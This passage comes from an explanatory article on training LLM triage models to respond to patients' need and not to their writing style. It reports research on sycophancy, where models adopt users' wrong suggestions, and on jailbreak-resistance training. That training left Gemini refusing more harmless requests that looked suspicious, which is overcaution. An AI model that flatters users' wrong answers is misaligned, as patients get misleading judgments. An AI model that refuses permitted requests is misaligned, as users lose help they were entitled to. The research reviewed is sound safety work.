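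Rewriting also helped little with the stigmatising clinical notes that Huang and colleagues tested, even though the researchers defined doubt, blame and insult for the models and told them to keep every objective fact. Step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat more. Perhaps money worries and metaphors are easy to separate from the symptoms, whereas "insists that his pain is a 10" looks like an ordinary clinical fact. The researchers suggest that models respond to such language without being able to identify it.

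A restating step can also remove too much. Singh and colleagues told their models to drop emotions, family pressures and any mention of who had brought the patient in. That would erase the main symptom from a message about panic or despair. It could also matter in the case with the spirits, where the patient had dementia and his son had brought him in after noticing changes in his behaviour. For triage, the instruction should tell the model to keep these details as reported facts, such as "says she is terrified" or "son reports a change in personality". A housing office would also need to keep the money worries.

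Staff cannot catch these errors if they read only the statement. In a report on social work, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warns that official records can misrepresent people's experiences in new ways when AI transcription tools write the documents, according to the Probation Institute's summary, *Scribe and Prejudice*. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own account visible to the clinician.

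But showing staff the original message also exposes them to its spelling and tone. One compromise is for a nurse to set a provisional priority from the statement, then read the message to check the statement for errors and omissions. The system could link each fact in the statement to the words that support it. The nurse could then look for facts with no supporting words, which the model probably invented, and for sentences in the message not linked to any fact, which may contain something the model missed.

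## Training a model to track need

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, whereas a restating step changes the model's input. The adjustments are made to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For the model to learn to track need, the loss has to count both wrong urgency levels and cases where two wordings of the same request get different answers.

### The training target

Suppose a developer has n requests, each in two wordings, xᵢ and xᵢ′, with the same correct urgency yᵢ. The model f gives a probability to each urgency level. A suitable loss is

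Loss = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ)] + λ (1/n) Σ d(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′))

- ℓ is the error on one message. It is small if the model gave the correct level a high probability.
- w(yᵢ) is a weight that makes mistakes on urgent requests cost more.
- d is the distance between the model's answers to the two wordings.
- λ (lambda) sets how much a disagreement counts compared with a wrong urgency level.

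The weight w matters because urgent requests are rare. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) compared small models on emergency patients' complaints invented by GPT-4. One model labelled 96.4% of the complaints correctly but found only 59.4% of the urgent ones. A simpler model based on word frequencies labelled 81.0% correctly but found 87.3% of the urgent ones, so it would be the safer filter.

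The disagreement penalty cannot teach triage alone, because a model that calls everything routine would incur none.

### When the penalty is too large

If both wordings express the same need, a perfect model could satisfy both parts of the loss, and the size of λ would hardly matter. A large λ does harm when rewriting has changed the evidence.

Suppose a program that writes the pairs often turns "unbearable" pain into "quite bad" pain. Among real patients, 60% of those who write "unbearable" have an emergency, compared with 20% of those who write "quite bad". The model has to choose a probability a for the first phrase and b for the second. If the phrases are equally common and the loss uses squared errors, training minimises

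(a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.2)² + λ(a − b)²

The best choice has a gap of a − b = 0.4 / (1 + 2λ), centred on the average of 40%.

| λ | "Unbearable" | "Quite bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |

A clinic that calls back everyone above 45% would call the patients with unbearable pain if λ were 0 or 0.5, but would call nobody if λ were 2 or 10.

A developer can reduce this risk by discarding pairs in which the need has changed and adding separately labeled versions in which a decisive fact changes. The developer can then try several values of λ and reject any that makes the model less sensitive to need on new messages.

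### Adding labelled pairs

The simplest method is to set λ to zero and put both wordings in the training data with the same label. Kondapally and colleagues similarly trained a model to rate two dialects equally, which narrowed the gap in ratings for about half the traits they measured.

Models are often trained on triage labels, but usually without the pairs. For *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on expert-written cases and about 117,000 others with triage levels assigned by nurses. They audited this model and nine others using altered versions of cases, such as ones in which the patient needs an interpreter. They did not test whether training on pairs helps.

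### Consistency training

Consistency training needs no labels, because the model supplies its own. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version that most later work builds on:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers add a misleading cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
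3. They train the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

For triage, the model's answer to a fluent message would become the target for the plain version.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 10,000 multiple-choice examples in which the user suggested an answer. They also trained a control model on its own answers to unaltered questions. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it.

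| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

(The average includes two cues that the researchers measured by how often the model changed its answer.)

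Accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model's fell as much. A more worrying side effect was that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly.

The most relevant result for triage is that training a model to resist suggestions did not make its answers more consistent across wordings. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the answers varied across them. On their scale, 0 bits means every paraphrase gets the same answer, and 1 bit is the variation when answers split evenly between two options. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, the same as for the control. A triage developer would therefore need training pairs that vary the wording itself.

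### Later versions and their side effects

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions on 67.8% of questions before training and 79.5% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted them on 86.0% and rose only to 89.2%. Each model's accuracy on questions without suggestions changed by about one percentage point. A variant that matches the model's internal activity instead of its words worked about as well for Gemma but hardly helped Gemini.

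The same study shows that such training can go too far. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered when they looked suspicious also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. A triage model might similarly learn to discount every message that resembles an exaggerated one.

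Consistency training also copies the model's mistakes. In the earlier audit example, the system missed 40 of 400 fluent emergencies and 60 of the plain versions. If training gave every plain version the same priority as its fluent version, 32 of the 60 missed plain messages would get the right priority. But 12 plain messages that the system had escalated correctly would become misses, because it had missed their fluent versions. Irpan and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only prompts where the model's original behaviour was safe. A triage developer could do the same with reference labels, but the method would then no longer be label-free.

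In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used a different method. The model answers the question with the cue, and a frozen copy, given only the original question, scores each word of that answer. Training then favours the words that the frozen copy scores as likely. Across three models, this lowered the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method lowered it to 11.2%. The new method also largely avoided the older method's losses on other tasks, which reached 28 points on one mathematics test.

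### Good cues lose their influence too

All these tests of sycophancy used wrong suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct ones. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of consistency training. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence on the models' answers as wrong ones did, even when compared on the same questions.

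In triage, "I think this is an emergency" is sometimes a useful cue. In the earlier example, it should have raised the estimated chance of serious illness from 20% to 33%. A model that had learned to ignore it would still estimate 20%.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the training targets, but that mostly weakened the training overall. They cite a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained models with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers regardless of the cue. Those models still performed well when the cue was right.

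The researchers had put every training cue before the question, and the training worked much less well when the cue came after the answer options. Two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong cues at the end of the prompt. If a clinic trained a model only on messages that opened with a plea for help, a plea in the last line might still raise a message's priority.

Consistency training can make an already sycophantic model worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models various faults and then applied seven consistency methods. Each method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. These models were extreme cases by design, but a triage model that reliably gives plainly worded messages low priority has a similar kind of stable fault.

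### Learning from an ideal reasoner

A developer could train a model to give a cue the right weight instead of training it to ignore the cue. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with flight recommendations. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then shown which one the user preferred. An ideal program used Bayes' rule to infer the user's preferences from these choices.

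The researchers trained one copy of each model on the flights users chose and another on the ideal program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round. The ideal program scored 81%, and guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the ideal program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
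| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's educated guesses worked better than training on the right answers. The skill also carried over to new tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma scored 66% after Bayesian training, compared with 53% after training on right answers. On a shopping task, the scores were 73% and 61%.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of the trained Gemma models. The Bayesian-trained model had more accurate internal estimates of the user's preferences and, to some extent, used them when recommending a flight. This is encouraging for triage because the untrained models in *BayesBench* identified patients' styles but did not reliably adjust for them.

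The headache example suggests why educated guesses might teach triage better than outcomes do. Suppose a woman who wrote only "I have had a headache since yesterday" turns out to have a bleed. Training on outcomes would label her message "emergency", although it implied only about a 0.7% chance of a bleed. An ideal reasoner would give the model 0.7% as its target, and could recommend asking about the onset. The outcomes of thousands of similar messages would average to the same figure, but few clinics have enough bleeds to learn from.

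However, people have to supply the ideal reasoner's assumptions about how patients write, and training will pass any mistakes in them on to the model. In the earlier "worst pain ever" example, the chance of serious illness was 21% if half the writers exaggerate. If only one in ten does, the same calculation gives 47%. If the reasoner assumed half when the true figure was one in ten, it would train the model to treat these messages as about half as urgent as they are.

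| Training method | Main tests so far | Tested on triage? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without paired wordings | Emergency cases and invented complaints | Yes |
| Equal ratings for paired dialects | Ratings of people's traits | No |
| Consistency training | Multiple-choice questions and jailbreaks | No |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | Flights, hotels and shopping | No |

### What the reward favours

Developers often follow this kind of training with a stage in which a reward model scores the answers. If raters find a request more convincing when it is polished, they may prefer "urgent" for the polished version and "routine" for the plain one. The reward model would learn that preference, and training on its scores would teach it to the triage model. Nobody appears to have measured this in triage, but the formula for training on rewards shows how large the effect could be.

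Suppose a model initially rates a type of request as urgent half the time, whether the wording is polished or plain. The reward model scores "urgent" one point above "routine" for polished requests, but only half a point above for plain ones. After training with a strength (β) of 2, the model would answer "urgent" for 88% of polished requests and 73% of plain ones, a 15-point gap created by the reward alone. If the developer instead used the average score difference of 0.75 points for both versions, the model would answer "urgent" 82% of the time for each.

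A developer can check for this before training by having the reward model score "urgent" and "routine" for both requests in each of a few hundred pairs. Africa and Mani prove a related result, that when higher-scoring answers are more likely to have a fault, picking the highest-scoring of several answers does not make that fault less common. Raters could also judge each request from a neutral list of facts, without seeing the original wording.

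### Which labels to trust

Past triage decisions are the easiest labels to obtain, and they contain information about need. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) cites a 2003 study of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in which hospitals admitted 83% of patients in the most urgent category and 4% in the least urgent. But Basu also describes inequities in Californian triage data, where nurses under-triaged Black men 41% more often than White women.

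A disagreement penalty cannot repair biased labels. Suppose nurses gave the right level to 95% of emergencies described fluently and 85% of those described plainly. A model trained on those labels with a very large penalty would tend towards 90% for both. The gap would close, but partly because accuracy fell for the fluently described emergencies.

A panel of physicians can provide better labels, especially if they judge the facts without seeing the original wording, but their agreement varies by decision. On the messages with colourful wording that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, individual physicians matched the panel's original answer 89.7% of the time on visits but only 77.0% on home care. When a panel splits two to one, a developer could set the target for the majority's answer at 67% instead of treating it as certain. Panel members can still share a prejudice or overlook an illness.

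Later outcomes, such as a diagnosis or an emergency admission, can reveal what the panel missed. Wording can still affect these outcomes indirectly, through the care that follows. Suppose 100 fluent and 100 plain writers have the same emergency, and a clinic promptly sees 90 of the fluent writers and 80 of the plain ones. If prompt care prevents half of the admissions that would otherwise occur, 55 fluent writers and 60 plain writers are admitted. A model trained on admissions would then rate the plain writers as sicker. Training on the number of tests each patient received could produce the opposite error, because patients whom the clinic overlooks get fewer tests.

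Outcomes also depend on facts that nobody could have known from the message, and they are missing for people who never return. Panel labels seem the better choice for most training. Outcomes are more useful for finding dangerous cases that both the panel and the model rated too low, which the panel can then review.

### Ignoring style or allowing for it

A developer has to decide whether the model should ignore style or use it to interpret what people say. Ignoring style is much easier to check, because two requests that differ only in style should always get the same priority.

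A model that accounts for how people describe their symptoms could help those who understate them. Suppose some people describe symptoms plainly and others understate them, and one in ten people in each group is seriously ill. Those who describe symptoms plainly write "a bit uncomfortable" in 10% of serious cases and 40% of minor ones, while those who understate write it in 70% of serious cases and 80% of minor ones. Someone who writes the phrase then has about a 3% chance of being seriously ill if they describe symptoms plainly, and about a 9% chance if they understate. A model that ignores this difference could leave people who understate waiting too long.

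It is hard to know which patients understate their symptoms. If a clinic can compare a patient's earlier messages with how ill the patient turned out to be, it has evidence about that individual. Without such a record, a model would have to guess from signs of age, occupation or ethnic group, which is stereotyping. Using the guess only to raise priority doesn't remove the problem when appointments are limited, because moving one person up moves someone else down.

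It is also hard to tell whether the model has made the right allowance. Some differences in priority between paired messages would now be correct, so the developer would need to know how large each difference should be, and hardly anyone has that data.

Ignoring spelling, script, grammar and dialect is the better default, except when they show signs of sudden confusion. Tone needs more care. If a message seems understated, the system could ask, "Is this stopping you from doing anything you normally do?" The answer could then change the priority, so the model would not have to guess what kind of person wrote the message.

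### An experiment on training for need-tracking

Since nobody seems to have tested these paired methods on triage, a direct experiment would be valuable. It could work as follows:

1. Prepare real requests as for an audit, each with a panel's urgency label, a second version in another style and a third version in which a changed fact alters the urgency.
2. Train on some styles, such as typing errors, lower case, one dialect and an alarmed tone. Keep others for the test, such as a second dialect, second-language English and an understated tone. The test should also use new requests.
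3. Add claims such as "I think this is an emergency" to some messages, at the beginning, middle or end. Make them right half the time.
4. Train separate copies of one model on labelled originals only, labelled pairs, labelled pairs with several values of λ, and an ideal reasoner's answers. Give every copy the same number of examples, and compare them with an untrained copy.

The researchers should set the criteria for failure before they see any results. A method would fail if any of these happened:

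- The under-triage gap on the held-out styles shrank by less than half.
- Need sensitivity fell by more than 2 percentage points in any style.
- The model missed over 1 point more of the fluent emergencies than before.
- Correct claims of urgency lost more than half as much influence as wrong ones, a limit adapted from Gupta and colleagues.

The test would need about 2,500 pairs of emergency messages to distinguish a gap of 5 points from one of 2.5, if flip rates were like those in the audit example. The difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. If one message in 20 is an emergency, the researchers would have to start with 50,000 messages, roughly what Noora Health's nurses answer in a month. Several clinics could pool their messages, or the researchers could train on invented requests and save the real ones for the test.
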